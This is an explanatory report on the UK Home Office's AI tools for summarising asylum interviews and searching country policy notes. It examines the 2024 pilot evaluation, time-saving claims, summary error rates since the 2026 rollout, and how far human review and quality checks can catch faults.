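# The UK Home Office's AI tools for summarising asylum interviews and searching country policy

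## How an asylum claim is decided and what the two tools do

Officials at the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, use two software tools when they decide asylum claims: Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) and Asylum Policy Search (APS). ACS turns the transcript of an asylum interview into a short summary. APS is a chat-based tool that finds and summarises the department's documents on conditions in the countries people have fled. Both run on a large language model, a system that generates text by predicting one word after another. The Home Office describes both tools as aids that cannot replace any part of the work of the decision-maker, the official who grants or refuses the claim.

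The department piloted the tools between May and December 2024. The main public account of the pilots is the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). Both tools are now in everyday use. APS reached all decision-makers during 2025, and ACS went live on 27 April 2026, according to *Asylum*, Home Office minister Alex Norris's written answer to a parliamentary question (2026). The tools' stated purpose is to speed up the work of decision-makers, who spend much of their time reading transcripts and looking for country information.

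### The path of a claim

An adult's asylum claim normally passes through four stages. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion that barristers wrote for the Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign group, in March 2026, describes them in detail. At the screening interview, applicants give biometric information, answer initial questions and produce any relevant documents. At the later substantive interview, they are expected to explain in full why they need protection. This interview takes place in private, in person or by video, in the applicant's first language or another they understand. The Home Office usually makes an audio recording and a transcript, and the applicant or their lawyer can have both.

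Open Rights Group understands that the Home Office is also gradually introducing automated transcription for asylum interviews, and knows of no published information on its accuracy. Where it is used, ACS summarises the automated transcript, and a mistake in the transcript can pass into the summary.

A decision-maker, who may not have conducted the interview and so may know the applicant only from the file, then considers the claim and gives a written decision. The outcome can be refugee status, humanitarian protection, limited permission to stay, or refusal. Refused applicants can ordinarily appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, where a judge hears the case. A bill that had passed its third reading by late November 2026 will eventually replace the tribunal with an independent appeals body, according to the Home Office's *How the government has gripped the migration system in 6 charts* (2026).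 Children's claims follow separate rules, as do claims on a streamlined route for manifestly well-founded cases.

Decision-makers use ACS after the substantive interview, once a transcript exists. In the pilot, they used APS both before the interview and when writing the decision.

### What the decision-maker has to establish

Under the 1951 Refugee Convention, a refugee is someone outside their country who has a well-founded fear of persecution there because of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. Sexual orientation can fall under the last of these. The applicant must actually be afraid, and the fear must have an objective basis.

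The Nationality and Borders Act 2022 splits the decision into two steps. The decision-maker first decides, on the balance of probabilities, whether the applicant has a characteristic that would cause them to fear persecution and whether they do fear it. If both are true, the decision-maker then asks whether there is a reasonable likelihood, a lower standard of proof, that the applicant would face persecution on return and would have no protection from it.

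Suppose an applicant tells the interviewer that he is gay and that police in his home city beat him for it. His own account is likely to be the main evidence of his sexuality and his fear. What would happen to him on return depends on the country's laws, how the police apply them and whether he could live safely in another region, and he may know only part of that. Country information also helps the decision-maker judge whether to believe him. The handbook of UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, treats knowledge of conditions in the country of origin as important in assessing credibility. Reports of police raids in that city in the month he names would support his story, but no general report can establish that the police beat him. The decision-maker therefore has to consider his account and the country information together.

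The barristers match ACS to the applicant's account and APS to the country information. They also stress that the Immigration Rules require decision-makers to consider all relevant facts. In *Karanakaran* (2000), the appeal judge Stephen Sedley held that "everything capable of having a bearing" on a claim must receive its due weight. An omission from a summary can therefore matter as much as a false statement. A date or the name of a militia may look marginal in a long interview, but a country report may confirm or contradict it.

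### The backlog

The Migration Observatory's *The UK's asylum backlog* (2026) distinguishes the queue for an initial Home Office decision from the queue of appeals before the courts. ACS and APS are used in the work on initial decisions. By July 2024, two months after the first pilot began, nearly 119,000 people were waiting for an initial decision. The latest detailed official count is in the Home Office's *How many people are in the UK asylum system?* (August 2026). EIN, an immigration law information service, quotes its figures for the end of June 2026 as 40,168 people in 32,401 cases, the lowest level since June 2019. One case can cover several family members. On 26 November 2026 the Home Office gave a rounded figure of 41,000 people.

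ACS can have contributed little to this fall. An earlier edition of the Home Office's *How many people are in the UK asylum system?* gave the queue as 64,426 people at the end of December 2025, so more than two-thirds of the drop between July 2024 and June 2026 came before the year ACS went live. APS had been available for longer, but the figures do not isolate its effect either. EIN reports that 115,872 people received an initial decision in the year to June 2026, about the same as the year before.

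The appeals queue, by contrast, has grown. It reached 90,341 cases at the end of June 2026, more than 17 times its level at the start of the decade, according to Jones (2026), in *UK asylum appeals backlog climbs to new record high*. That is nearly three times the number of cases awaiting an initial decision. Saving minutes at the decision stage is less useful if it leads to poorer decisions that lengthen the appeals queue, a problem the barristers also raise.

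### Asylum Case Summarisation

ACS gives a language model the finished interview transcript, which can run to 50 pages or more, and a prompt, the written instructions on what to extract and how to present it. The model then generates a concise summary. The decision-maker uses the summary to get to know the case, or to return to it after a gap, but must still read all the evidence before deciding. In the pilots, ACS saved an estimated 23 minutes per case. Neither the evaluation nor the ministers' answers give the length of a summary or its headings.

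The prompt shapes the result a good deal. An instruction to set out the applicant's reasons for fear would produce a very different document from an instruction to list inconsistencies in the same interview. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing from Open Rights Group and SOAS University of London, points out that the Home Office has refused to disclose the wording. The department appears to use the same prompt for every transcript, though the Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) objects that nothing guarantees this.

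The same paper quotes a Home Office assurance that ACS "does not learn and change based on user interaction". Open Rights Group replies that the tool can change in other ways, because staff may revise the prompt and Microsoft, whose Azure platform hosts the model, regularly updates and replaces model versions. Both can be true, since replacing the model can change how the tool behaves even if it learns nothing from its users. Open Rights Group gives no example of this happening to ACS, so its argument supports repeated testing but is not evidence of a fault.

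In the pilot version of ACS, summaries did not include references to the transcript passages they were based on. To check a statement that an applicant had been in prison twice, for example, a decision-maker had to search the transcript for both occasions. Some users told the Home Office that they saved little time for this reason. The designers had deliberately left references out to reduce the pilot's technical complexity, and the department noted that it could revisit the choice. The minister's descriptions of ACS from April 2026 do not mention references.

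Accounts differ on which tool has this gap. Open Rights Group attributes the complaint to one caseworker in the APS pilot. The evaluation reports it as a complaint about ACS from more than one interviewee, and EIN's report on the pilots also lists it as a limitation of ACS. The barristers' opinion correctly attributes the complaint to ACS but then assumes that APS has the same design. Users in the evaluation reported that APS gave sufficient information and references for most of their queries, which suggests otherwise.

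### Asylum Policy Search

With APS, the decision-maker types a question into a chat window. A likely example, the barristers suggest, is a question about the risk of violence against gay men in a given country and year. The tool searches two sets of Home Office documents. Country Policy and Information Notes (CPINs) cover conditions in a country and how decision-makers should assess claims from it. The other set contains responses to individual requests for country information, called Country of Origin Information Requests (COIRs). APS then answers with a summary of what it found. In the pilot, this saved an average of 37 minutes a case.

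The Home Office says decision-makers "need to access the full CPIN or COIR" as well as reading the answer from APS. It has not explained how the software enforces this requirement, if it does. The department says it deliberately limited what APS can do, to protect decision-makers' autonomy and avoid over-reliance on the tool. The barristers add that a decision-maker could open a document without considering it in full.

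Open Rights Group also criticises the material that APS draws on. CPINs are summaries of other reports, so APS summarises summaries, and CPINs can be slow to reflect events. Both weaknesses also affect a decision-maker who reads a CPIN without AI. However, APS adds another round of selection, and an answer in a chat window may look more current than the CPIN it is based on.

### Why generating text differs from searching it

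An ordinary search returns passages that already exist. A decision-maker who searches a CPIN for the word "police" sees each sentence that contains it, in the original wording and with the surrounding paragraphs. The search may miss a passage about "officers", but everything it returns comes directly from the source. A language model writes new sentences. It can drop a qualification, merge two events or add something that appears nowhere in the source, and the result will read just as smoothly. The barristers regard this creation of new text for the decision-maker to consider as the central fact about both tools.

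Their opinion lists several ways this can go wrong. Research has found that language models can give too much weight to the beginning and end of a long text, have trouble with ambiguity and subtext, and are less accurate about cultures that English-language writing covers poorly. None of the cited studies tested ACS or APS, so they don't show how often either tool fails. But the weaknesses are relevant to asylum interviews. A model could give too little weight to the long middle of a 50-page interview, and people who have been through violence or abuse may hint at it before they describe it.

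A colleague's handwritten note of an interview is also selective, but the colleague has read the transcript or sat in the room and can answer questions about what they left out. An AI summary can only be checked against its source, which is easier with APS than with ACS. APS answers draw on CPINs, which are published documents that anyone can open, including the applicant's lawyer. An ACS summary condenses a single confidential interview, and summaries in the pilot version had no page references to the transcript.

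### The model and its makers

The evaluation doesn't name the model or any supplier. It refers only to a "Large Language Model" for ACS and an "AI search assistant" for APS, and the minister's written answers use the same terms. In January 2026 the campaign group Open Rights Group identified the model behind ACS as OpenAI's GPT-4, running on Azure, with the data stored on Amazon's cloud. The trade publication Computing called it "GPT-4-based" in *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire*, a report on documents that another campaign group, Foxglove, obtained under freedom of information law.

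By June, Alsherif and Deen had named GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, as the one behind both tools, and the Open Rights Group repeated this in October in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*. Alsherif and Deen's briefing links to entries on the government's AI Knowledge Hub and to Home Office replies to information requests, so the name may well come from official material. The difference could be due to loose wording, or the department could have changed models between the pilot and the rollout. This matters because the 2024 accuracy figures apply to the version the Home Office tested then.

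The evidence on who built the tools is weaker. Open Rights Group says the company Methods Analytics developed them with the Home Office, and cites a LinkedIn post by the company about the evaluation.

Other parts of government have published more about comparable software. The Government Digital Service's public record for *GOV.UK Chat*, an assistant that helps people find their way around the government's website, names Anthropic as the outside company involved. It describes the method as retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system retrieves relevant documents and a model then writes an answer from them. APS may work similarly, since it also finds and summarises documents, but the Home Office's evaluation does not describe its architecture.

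### The rollout

APS became available to all asylum decision-makers from July 2025, according to Open Rights Group. On 25 November 2025, the minister told Parliament that all of them had access to it, and that ACS was at an advanced stage of development and would follow "in the new year" (Norris, 2025, *Asylum*). Open Rights Group said ACS was planned for January 2026.

ACS did not launch in January as planned. On 13 April the minister said it would launch later that month, but gave no reason for the delay (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*). A week later, Norris listed ACS among the tools "in use in asylum casework currently" but said in the same answer that it had not yet been rolled out operationally. It went live seven days after that.

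According to the minister's answers, every decision-maker can access APS, and ACS is operational. This is a narrower claim than Open Rights Group's, which now describes the tools as in use in every asylum decision. Another tool, to help caseworkers write asylum letters, was in development in November 2025.

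## What the 2024 pilots measured

The Home Office wanted to know whether the tools saved time and money, whether they changed the quality of decisions, and what users thought of them. For each tool, it compared a test group of decision-makers who had the tool with a comparison group who did not.

### How the pilots worked

The ACS pilot ran for two eight-week phases in two decision-making units, the offices that interview applicants and decide their claims. In the first phase, from May to June 2024, 60 decision-makers used ACS and 15 formed the comparison group. In the second, from September to October, there were 45 users and another comparison group of 15. The APS pilot ran in two other units from October to December, with 50 users and a comparison group of 30.

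The Home Office asked all participants to log each case they worked on. In the ACS pilot, they logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it, or about three per person in each phase. In the APS pilot, they logged 270 with the tool and 214 without it. APS users logged about five cases each and the comparison group about seven, which is surprising for a tool meant to speed up the work. Part-time staff, harder cases or patchy logging could explain the difference, but the department does not discuss it.

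The department chose the units because they were available, and it acknowledges that they may not be typical. It does not explain how it assigned decision-makers to the groups. If more experienced staff ended up in one group, the times would differ even if the tool had no effect. The decision-makers also reported their own times, and they knew whether they had a time-saving tool. For APS, the department checked that the two groups had a similar mix of nationalities and reasons for claiming asylum. It reports no such check for the ACS times, and it gives no margin of error for either tool's time saving.

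Norris told Parliament in April 2026 that the Cabinet Office's Evaluation Taskforce had reviewed and agreed the methods for both tools. That review gives some reassurance about the methods, but it does not make up for the small samples.

### The time savings

ACS saved 23 minutes, or 32% of the comparison group's average time to review a transcript. This implies that a review took about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 minutes with it.

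It is not obvious how the tool saved this time, since decision-makers must still read all the evidence. The Open Rights Group legal opinion doubts that anyone could save time while still considering the whole transcript carefully, and suspects that users rely on the summaries instead. But users told the Home Office that the summary refreshed their memory and pointed them to the basis of the claim, so it may have spared them a second reading of the transcript. Either explanation could account for the 23 minutes. The Home Office has published no measure of how much of each transcript the test group read, which would help to decide between them.

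Of the 37 minutes that APS users saved on country research, about 12 came before the interview and 25 when writing the decision. The evaluation doesn't express this saving as a percentage. Angela Eagle, then the minister for border security and asylum, told the radio station LBC that APS cut search time by "nearly half", Chambers reports in *AI deployed to reduce asylum backlog*. If that is right, country research took somewhat more than 74 minutes a case without the tool.

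### The "hour per case"

On 28 April 2025, the day before it published the evaluation, the Home Office said in a news story that AI "could save decision makers up to an hour per case". The story, *Sex offenders to be stripped of refugee protections*, was mainly about a change in the law. George Shirley, the department's director of asylum operations, told Chambers that the hour added the 23 minutes saved with ACS to the 37 minutes saved with APS.

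The pilots did not measure this combined saving, because they took place in different units and no group used both tools. The two savings may overlap. Users of each tool said it helped them familiarise themselves with a case, and someone who has already done that with an ACS summary may gain less from APS. The tools could also work better together than apart. Adding the two averages assumes that neither tool affects the time saved by the other.

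Chambers also multiplied the hour by the 90,686 cases then awaiting a decision, to reach "nearly 44 years of working time". This assumes a year of 52 forty-hour weeks with no holidays, and that every case still needed both a full transcript review and a full policy search. *An inspection of asylum casework*, by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration (Tuckett, 2026), gives staff turnover figures that imply roughly 2,000 decision-makers. Divided among them, the 44 years come to little more than a week of work each.

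### Accuracy of the summaries

Technical specialists reviewed every ACS summary before a decision-maker could use it. They removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases continued without a summary. If the specialists reviewed about one summary per logged case, they removed around 30.

The Home Office calls this "a small proportion", while the barristers call it "worryingly high", given that a wrong refusal can send someone back to persecution. The disagreement is hard to settle because the published figure does not separate invented facts from omissions, or a wrong date from a missing account of torture. Summaries written by experienced staff would sometimes fail the same check too, but the department has not published how often. The barristers quote advice from the government's own AI incubator, a team of specialist engineers, that departments should establish this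 kind of human baseline before they introduce a tool. The 9% also includes only the faults that the specialists found.

Because of this screening, the 23-minute saving applies to summaries that had passed a check. The evaluation compares only the time that decision-makers spent reviewing transcripts, and does not mention the specialists' time. To check a summary properly, a specialist has to compare it with the transcript. If that took more than 23 minutes, the check used more staff time than the summary saved. The Home Office could save the specialists' time by dropping the check, but decision-makers would then receive the faulty summaries too.

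The screening also limits what the pilot can show about the quality of decisions, because decision-makers never received the summaries that the specialists had identified as faulty. The pilot therefore did not test whether decision-makers would have noticed the faults or been misled by them. When an MP asked about the tools' error rates in April 2026, Norris still answered with the pilot figures for ACS.

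For APS, the Home Office reports no specialist check of this kind. Users said the tool gave sufficient information and references for 82% of their queries, and 79% of survey respondents were confident that it represented the CPINs accurately. The barristers object that this measures confidence, not accuracy, and that government guidance on testing AI stresses objective data. Users can easily tell whether an answer is useful, but they would have to read the CPIN to know whether it leaves out an important exception. APS users were supposed to open the full document, but the evaluation does not report how often they compared it with the answer.

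### How many people answered

The survey percentages come from small groups. After the first ACS phase, 26 of the 60 users replied. Only six of 45 replied after the second, so the Home Office left their answers out of the results. For APS, 39 of 50 users replied. The head counts in this table were calculated from the published percentages and response numbers.

| Tool | Response | Share | Approximate number of people |
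|---|---|---|---|
| ACS | Helped them understand the case quickly | 77% | 20 of 26 |
| ACS | Would keep using it | 65% | 17 of 26 |
| ACS | Gave the right amount of information | 42% | 11 of 26 |
| ACS | Not fully confident in the summaries | 23% | 6 of 26 |
| APS | Confident that it was accurate | 79% | 31 of 39 |
| APS | Could be developed to add further benefit | 75% | 29 of 39 |
| APS | Would keep using it | 54% | 21 of 39 |
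| APS | Not confident that it was accurate | 5% | 2 of 39 |

Alsherif and Deen write that "23% of caseworkers lacked full confidence in the outputs", but this figure represents six of 26 respondents, not 23% of all caseworkers. Even if the respondents had been a random sample, the share among all users could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 42%. They were not a random sample, since more than half of the first-phase users did not reply, and those with strong views may have been more likely to respond. The favourable results call for the same caution, because the majority who wanted to keep ACS was about 17 people, all of whom had seen only screened summaries.

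The department also interviewed 11 ACS users and 10 APS users. None of the ACS users thought the summaries had influenced their decisions or could do so. This is weak evidence against over-reliance, because people do not always notice what has influenced them. The barristers cite research on automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too much, and argue that it is a particular risk for decision-makers who are short of time.

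### The Calibre check

To find out whether the tools affected decisions, the Home Office reviewed a dip sample of decisions from the test and comparison groups in each pilot. It used Calibre, its system for recording quality checks. In both pilots, the share of "sustained" decisions was similar in the two groups, and the department concluded that neither tool had made decisions better or worse. In the ACS pilot, none of the reasons reviewers gave for not sustaining a decision related to the tool.

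The evaluation does not define "sustained". The word most naturally means that the reviewer thought the decision could stand, but more than one Calibre threshold might fit. Tuckett sets out Calibre's five scores and the results of the department's routine checks of about 3,000 asylum decisions in the year to March 2025, a period that includes the pilots.

| Score | What the assessor found | Share of decisions |
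|---|---|---|
| QS1 | Few or no minor errors | 39% |
| QS2 | Minor errors at or above a 20% threshold | 12% |
| QS3 | At least one significant error | 23% |
| QS4 | At least one fail error, but the outcome was probably correct | 19% |
| QS5 | At least one fail error, and the outcome was probably wrong or the error concerned a special policy such as safeguarding | 7% |

The Home Office counts only QS1 and QS2 as satisfactory, which gives a pass rate of 51%. According to *A quick one from me on the stats*, a post on an immigration newsletter, the published statistics count QS1 to QS4 as "correct". By that standard, 93% pass. "Sustained" could refer to either standard. If it means satisfactory, matching the comparison group is a modest achievement, because about half of all decisions did not meet that standard.

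Official accounts of Calibre describe a check on the quality of casework. In January 2026 Norris told Parliament that each assessment rates the impact of casework errors against agreed marking standards, and Tuckett describes the scores in the same way. An assessor can mark down a grant as well as a refusal. The barristers instead understand the check as a comparison of case outcomes, to see whether similar proportions of decisions went the same way with and without the tool. EIN's *Home Office to expand AI use in asylum decision-making* also describes it as a review of case outcomes. But the footnote in the evaluation that the barristers cite refers to the outcome of quality assessments, not of asylum claims. The evaluation compares case outcomes separately, to check for bias.

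The barristers' broader objection, which does not depend on this reading, is that the Home Office should have measured how well the tools identified the facts that matter to a claim. Calibre assesses the finished decision. If ACS leaves out a threat that the applicant described, the omission will affect the Calibre result only if it affects the decision and the assessor notices it. To trace the error to ACS, the assessor would probably also need to see the summary, and the evaluation does not state whether assessors did.

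### Why similar results are weak evidence

The Home Office has not published the size of the dip samples. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), the ICO, the UK's information rights regulator, ruled that the department could withhold other details of the evaluation that a member of the public had requested. It accepted that the exemptions for policy formulation and for information provided in confidence applied.

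The ACS comparison group logged 95 cases, so the Home Office presumably reviewed no more than 95 from that group, and it may have reviewed far fewer. Tuckett reports that the target for routine checks was once 3.5% of decisions, which would be about three cases from this group.

Suppose the sample was larger, with 30 decisions from each group. If "sustained" meant satisfactory, about 15 decisions in each group would normally pass. With numbers this small, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 20 percentage points between the groups, so a real fall in quality of that size could go undetected. If "sustained" instead covered everything up to QS4, about two decisions in each group would normally fail, and a tool that doubled the failure rate would add only two more. Even a review of all 429 logged ACS cases would have had only about an even chance of detecting such a doubling.

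The quality scores are not fully reliable either. For the year to October 2025, Tuckett's inspectors calculated from Calibre data that 54% of decisions were satisfactory, while the Home Office's own analysis gave 62%. The inspectors could not reconcile the two figures. Inconsistent scoring would make a small difference between the pilot groups even harder to detect.

The results show no sign of harm, but they cannot rule it out. The Home Office reflects this uncertainty in its summary, where it writes that the tools "did not appear" to affect decision quality. But its conclusion that ACS "did not impact on decision quality" is stronger than the data support.

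### The evaluation's own limits

The department acknowledges that the pilots could not show whether the tools affect some groups of applicants differently. In the ACS pilot, it found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, but the numbers were too small to test every characteristic. For APS, outcomes were similar across nationalities and reasons for claiming asylum. According to the evaluation, the department has completed equality impact assessments for both tools, but it has not published them. The barristers consider it unacceptable to roll out the tools after such limited testing for bias.

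The evaluation also reaches no finding on value for money. The Home Office says it would need a larger sample, the full cost of deployment, and a better understanding of how the wider asylum system would have to change to benefit from the time savings.

The department recommended addressing any limitations found in the pilots before a full rollout, monitoring accuracy, quality and use continuously in the early stages, and carrying out a full, larger-scale evaluation after deployment.

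## Errors since rollout and who catches them

In the pilot, specialists removed faulty ACS summaries before any decision-maker received them. Since the tool went live on 27 April 2026, specialists have checked only a sample, so decision-makers have to find most of the faults themselves, and some kinds are much easier to find than others.

### How a summary can go wrong

A language model can invent facts, leave out important ones or merge two events into one. It can also remove ambiguity. Suppose an applicant says her attackers may have been militiamen, because she thought she recognised their jackets. If the summary states that militiamen attacked her, she will seem to have changed her story when she later says she doesn't know who they were.

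An essay published by the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation, argues that asylum interviews are especially vulnerable to this. People often describe trauma in fragments and through an interpreter, and a polished summary may flatten "the very texture that proves a claim". The essay adds that readers find a tidy story persuasive. It presents no measurements, but the concern is reasonable because a summariser is likely to cut hesitation and uncertainty.

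In an invented example, a woman tells her interviewer that police arrested her at a demonstration in March 2021 and let her go two days later, when her father paid them. She also says that in November 2022 soldiers took her from her home, held her for three weeks and beat her. The summary merges the two detentions into one: "Police detained the applicant at a demonstration in November 2022 and released her when her father paid."

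At her screening interview, the woman mentioned an arrest in March 2021. A decision-maker who compares that record with the summary will find two dates for what looks like the same arrest, and may doubt her. A CPIN describing mass arrests at demonstrations in March 2021 no longer seems to support her account. The summary also omits the beating. Yet most of the sentence has some basis in the transcript, and a decision-maker who searches for "demonstration" or "father" will find a passage that appears to confirm it. They have to read her accounts of both detentions to discover the mistake.

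Omissions are harder to spot than inventions because they give the decision-maker no statement to check. If an invented statement came with a source reference, the decision-maker could open the passage and see that it did not support the statement. Without a reference, they would have to search the whole transcript and might wonder whether they had missed the right page. To find an omission, they have to read the whole transcript and notice which relevant facts the summary lacks. References would help a little even here, because a long run of pages with no references to it might contain something the model left out.

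Illingworth (2026) points out in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, an article for the newsletter Slow AI, that applicants do not see the summaries, although they would recognise a missing fact more easily than anyone else.

### What the specialists found

The main evidence on errors in live use comes from a six-month investigation that Open Rights Group published on 12 October 2026. It drew on ministers' answers and letters, as well as Home Office replies to freedom of information requests. Between April and July 2026, Home Office specialists checked a dip sample of 203 ACS summaries. They passed 139 and failed 45 (22%).

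These two results account for 184 of the 203 summaries. The specialists may have flagged the other 19 without failing them, since Illingworth explains that a summary goes to a second review if it fails or if someone flags it. The specialists reviewed 56 summaries a second time and failed 30 of them, which is 15% of the original 203.

The Home Office described the pass mark in a September 2026 freedom of information reply, which Illingworth quotes. A summary fails if specialists judge it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or score it 2 or below for consistency, meaning factual agreement with the interview. Relevance, another of the five criteria they score, covers whether the summary leaves out the most important facts, but a low relevance score alone does not fail it.

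A specialist could still fail a summary with a glaring omission because it would be of little use for orientation. For example, a summary of a political activist's interview that never mentioned politics would presumably fail. A summary with a smaller omission, such as the name of the militia that threatened the applicant, could pass.

Open Rights Group compares the results with the pilot's and concludes that the error rate is now significantly higher, but the two checks differed in several ways.

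| | Pilot, 2024 | Live use, April to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | All of them | 203 |
| Grounds for failure | Inaccurate or missing information | Not useful for orientation, or a low consistency score |
| Share that failed | 9% | 22% at first review, 15% after second review |

The changed grounds for failure could have raised or lowered the rate. Missing information was enough to fail a summary in the pilot, so the current test is more lenient on omissions. But an accurate summary can now fail for being unhelpful, which was not a stated ground in 2024. The interviews may also have been harder to summarise, and the department may have changed the prompt or the model.

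In its account of the investigation, *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* (2026), the Electronic Immigration Network (EIN) does not report how the specialists chose the 203 summaries. If they picked them at random, the true failure rate is probably between about 17% and 28% at first review, and between about 11% and 20% after second review. If they started with summaries that looked doubtful, the failure rates they found are too high.

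The 22% therefore can't show that ACS has become less accurate since the pilot. Even the 15% is only just far enough above 9% to make chance an unlikely explanation, without allowing for the different pass marks. But the results are no evidence that the department had fixed the pilot's problems before rollout. The technology magazine WIRED reported that the failures were often due to factual errors or misrepresentations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). Most of the failures were therefore probably not summaries that were accurate but unhelpful.

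### How many summaries nobody checked

Open Rights Group also says that specialists checked just 0.3% of the summaries ACS generated between April and July. The figure is an estimate, because the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. Illingworth's calculation uses the department's average of 17,515 cases a month, or about 70,000 over four months. The 203 summaries checked are 0.3% of that total.

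The true share is probably higher, because ACS was live for only three months and a few days of that period. The 17,515 must also include cases at other stages, since fewer than 10,000 people a month received an initial decision in the year to June 2026. If ACS had produced one summary for each of those people, it would have produced about 30,000 by the end of July, and the specialists would have checked 0.7% of them.

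Whichever total is right, 203 summaries are enough for a rough estimate of the failure rate, as long as the specialists chose them fairly. A sample's precision depends much more on its size than on the share of the total it covers. The low share still matters, because managers can use a dip sample to detect a problem, but it doesn't help applicants whose summaries fall outside it. If 15% of 30,000 summaries were faulty, decision-makers received about 4,500 faulty summaries, and the specialists looked at only 30 of them.

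The pilot's check on every ACS summary before use has ended, but the dip sample is a form of quality assurance. Open Rights Group's finding that there is "no quality assurance" for the summaries therefore goes too far.

### A reconstruction of the prompt

Outsiders cannot repeat the specialists' check because the Home Office has published neither the prompt nor the completed marking forms. Illingworth instead wrote a substitute prompt, played the applicant in an asylum interview and ran the transcript through a model a hundred times to see how the summary changed. Language models usually generate each word with some randomness, so the same prompt and transcript can produce different summaries.

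The exercise is an illustration, not a test of ACS. The department's prompt may contain instructions Illingworth did not guess, and its settings may allow less variation. A single staged interview also can't represent thousands of real ones. The Home Office could find out how much ACS's summaries vary by running the tool repeatedly on the same transcript. If the summaries differ in substance, whether a key fact reaches the decision-maker depends partly on chance.

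### Whether the decision-maker will notice

Ministers' main answer to concerns about errors is that a human remains in the loop. Norris told Parliament on 28 April 2026 that decision-makers cannot use ACS to decide a claim and must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding. A Home Office spokesperson similarly told WIRED in October that the tools "cannot be used in isolation".

This is right in a narrow sense, since ACS produces only a summary and a person signs the decision. But a summary can still influence the decision because, as Alsherif and Deen object, it can filter out relevant facts. The safeguard works only if the decision-maker reads the transcript closely enough to notice what the summary gets wrong or leaves out.

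Critics doubt that this happens, because the 23 minutes saved in the Home Office pilot came out of the time spent reviewing transcripts. Illingworth concludes that the saving exists only "to the extent that the summary replaces the record".

That is too strong, because a summary can also help someone read the full interview faster. Someone who begins a 50-page interview without knowing what the asylum claim is about has to work out which names and dates matter, and may have to go back when a later answer changes the meaning of an earlier one. A reader who already knows the outline can read it in one pass. The pilot's pace of about 49 minutes a review works out at roughly a minute a page, which is quick but possible for text set out as questions and answers.

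However, knowing what to expect can make the reading less independent as well as faster. In the invented example, a decision-maker who has read the summary expects one detention. They may mistake the first arrest for the detention in the summary and assume that the applicant has confused the date. The summary can therefore mislead them even if they read every page, as the rules require.

This is one form of automation bias, which Open Rights Group's legal opinion links to time pressure. The Chief Inspector's report provides evidence of that pressure. Tuckett reports that in a July 2025 survey, only 12 of 252 decision-makers agreed that their targets were at the right level. 84% said senior managers prioritised the quantity of their work, and 2% said its quality. The department raised productivity targets that month, when none of its core decision-making units was meeting its quality target.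 Staff unhappy with their targets may have been more likely to answer the survey, but the inspectors heard the same complaint during their visits.

Many decision-makers also have little experience. Tuckett found that those who left had typically been in the job for about 11 months, and 44% of survey respondents had received no mentoring. A new decision-maker who has read few transcripts has more reason to welcome a summary, but is probably less likely to notice that something is missing from it.

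In files that predate the rollout, Tuckett's inspectors also found poor recording and assessment of relevant facts, and interviews that did not properly explore them. This makes it less safe to assume that decision-makers read carefully before ACS arrived. ACS cannot recover an answer that the interviewer cut short. But a good summary might remind a hurried decision-maker of a fact they would otherwise have forgotten, so the tool could prevent some errors while causing others. Neither the pilot nor the dip sample measured whether it prevents more errors than it causes.

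Figures for the asylum system as a whole don't show whether ACS saves time. EIN reports that Open Rights Group calculates that the average monthly number of initial decisions since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and the average time from interview to decision was 29% longer. This doesn't show that ACS caused the slowdown, because the queue had shrunk sharply by then and the remaining cases may have been older or more complex.

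### The other safeguards

Ministers also point to routine quality checks, specialist testing, training and a feedback inbox.

Quality assessors check, among other things, whether the decision-maker considered all the documents submitted in support of a claim, Norris told Parliament. They can see from a decision letter whether it deals with a medical report, but much less easily whether its writer read a particular page of the transcript. The check does not cover the ACS summary itself. Anna Turley, who succeeded Norris as the responsible minister, confirmed this in August, according to Illingworth. If the decision-maker repeats a mistake from the summary, an assessor who goes back to the transcript may catch it, but would not learn that ACS had caused it.

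Tuckett reports that the Home Office has reduced its target for routine quality-assurance sampling to 2% of decisions. Senior caseworkers are supposed to check the work of the technical specialists who carry out quality assurance, but some units were not doing these checks. In the year to October 2025, senior caseworkers who did check found only 38% of the specialists' assessments of decisions satisfactory.

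The inbox depends on decision-makers noticing a fault and taking the time to report it. Norris mentioned it in April as a route for feedback. Illingworth says it received seven reports about ACS summaries in four months, and warns that voluntary channels always miss problems. Some decision-makers may have spotted an error and simply ignored the summary. If the dip sample is even roughly representative, decision-makers reported only a tiny fraction of the faulty summaries. The department can't treat the low number of reports as a sign that the tool is working well.

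The main safeguard for APS has ended. In the same April answer, Norris said that specialists were still testing the tool with the Country Policy and Information Team, which produces the CPINs. EIN reports that by August, Turley had confirmed that this testing had stopped. Open Rights Group says that APS now has no quality control for its generated text. Decision-makers can still check answers against the CPIN one at a time, but the department no longer has a running measure of how often the answers are wrong.

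Norris said on 17 April that all Home Office staff had to complete a general course called "AI for all" in 2025, and that caseworkers received comprehensive training on APS before its launch. Open Rights Group says that ministers and officials have given conflicting accounts of the training. Even good training is unlikely to solve the problem of omissions, because a decision-maker who knows that a summary may be incomplete still does not know what is missing.

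### What the Chief Inspector found

The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration is the only outside body to have examined AI in asylum casework inside the decision-making units, and its report covers the subject in one paragraph. Tuckett describes the use of AI as "in its infancy" and says of APS that "its effectiveness and reliability were varied", but doesn't explain how reliability varied or how the inspectors judged it. The finding doesn't cover ACS, which was not yet in general use when the inspection took place between June and December 2025.

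The staff survey in an annex covered 252 decision-makers, of whom 95 had used APS and six had used ACS. Among the 138 who gave a view on the AI tools they had used, 72 agreed that the tools provided accurate and relevant information, 21 disagreed and 45 were neutral. They were more divided on whether the tools had made them more productive, with 55 agreeing and 38 disagreeing. These answers measure opinion, not accuracy, and also cover other AI products, which 38 respondents had used.

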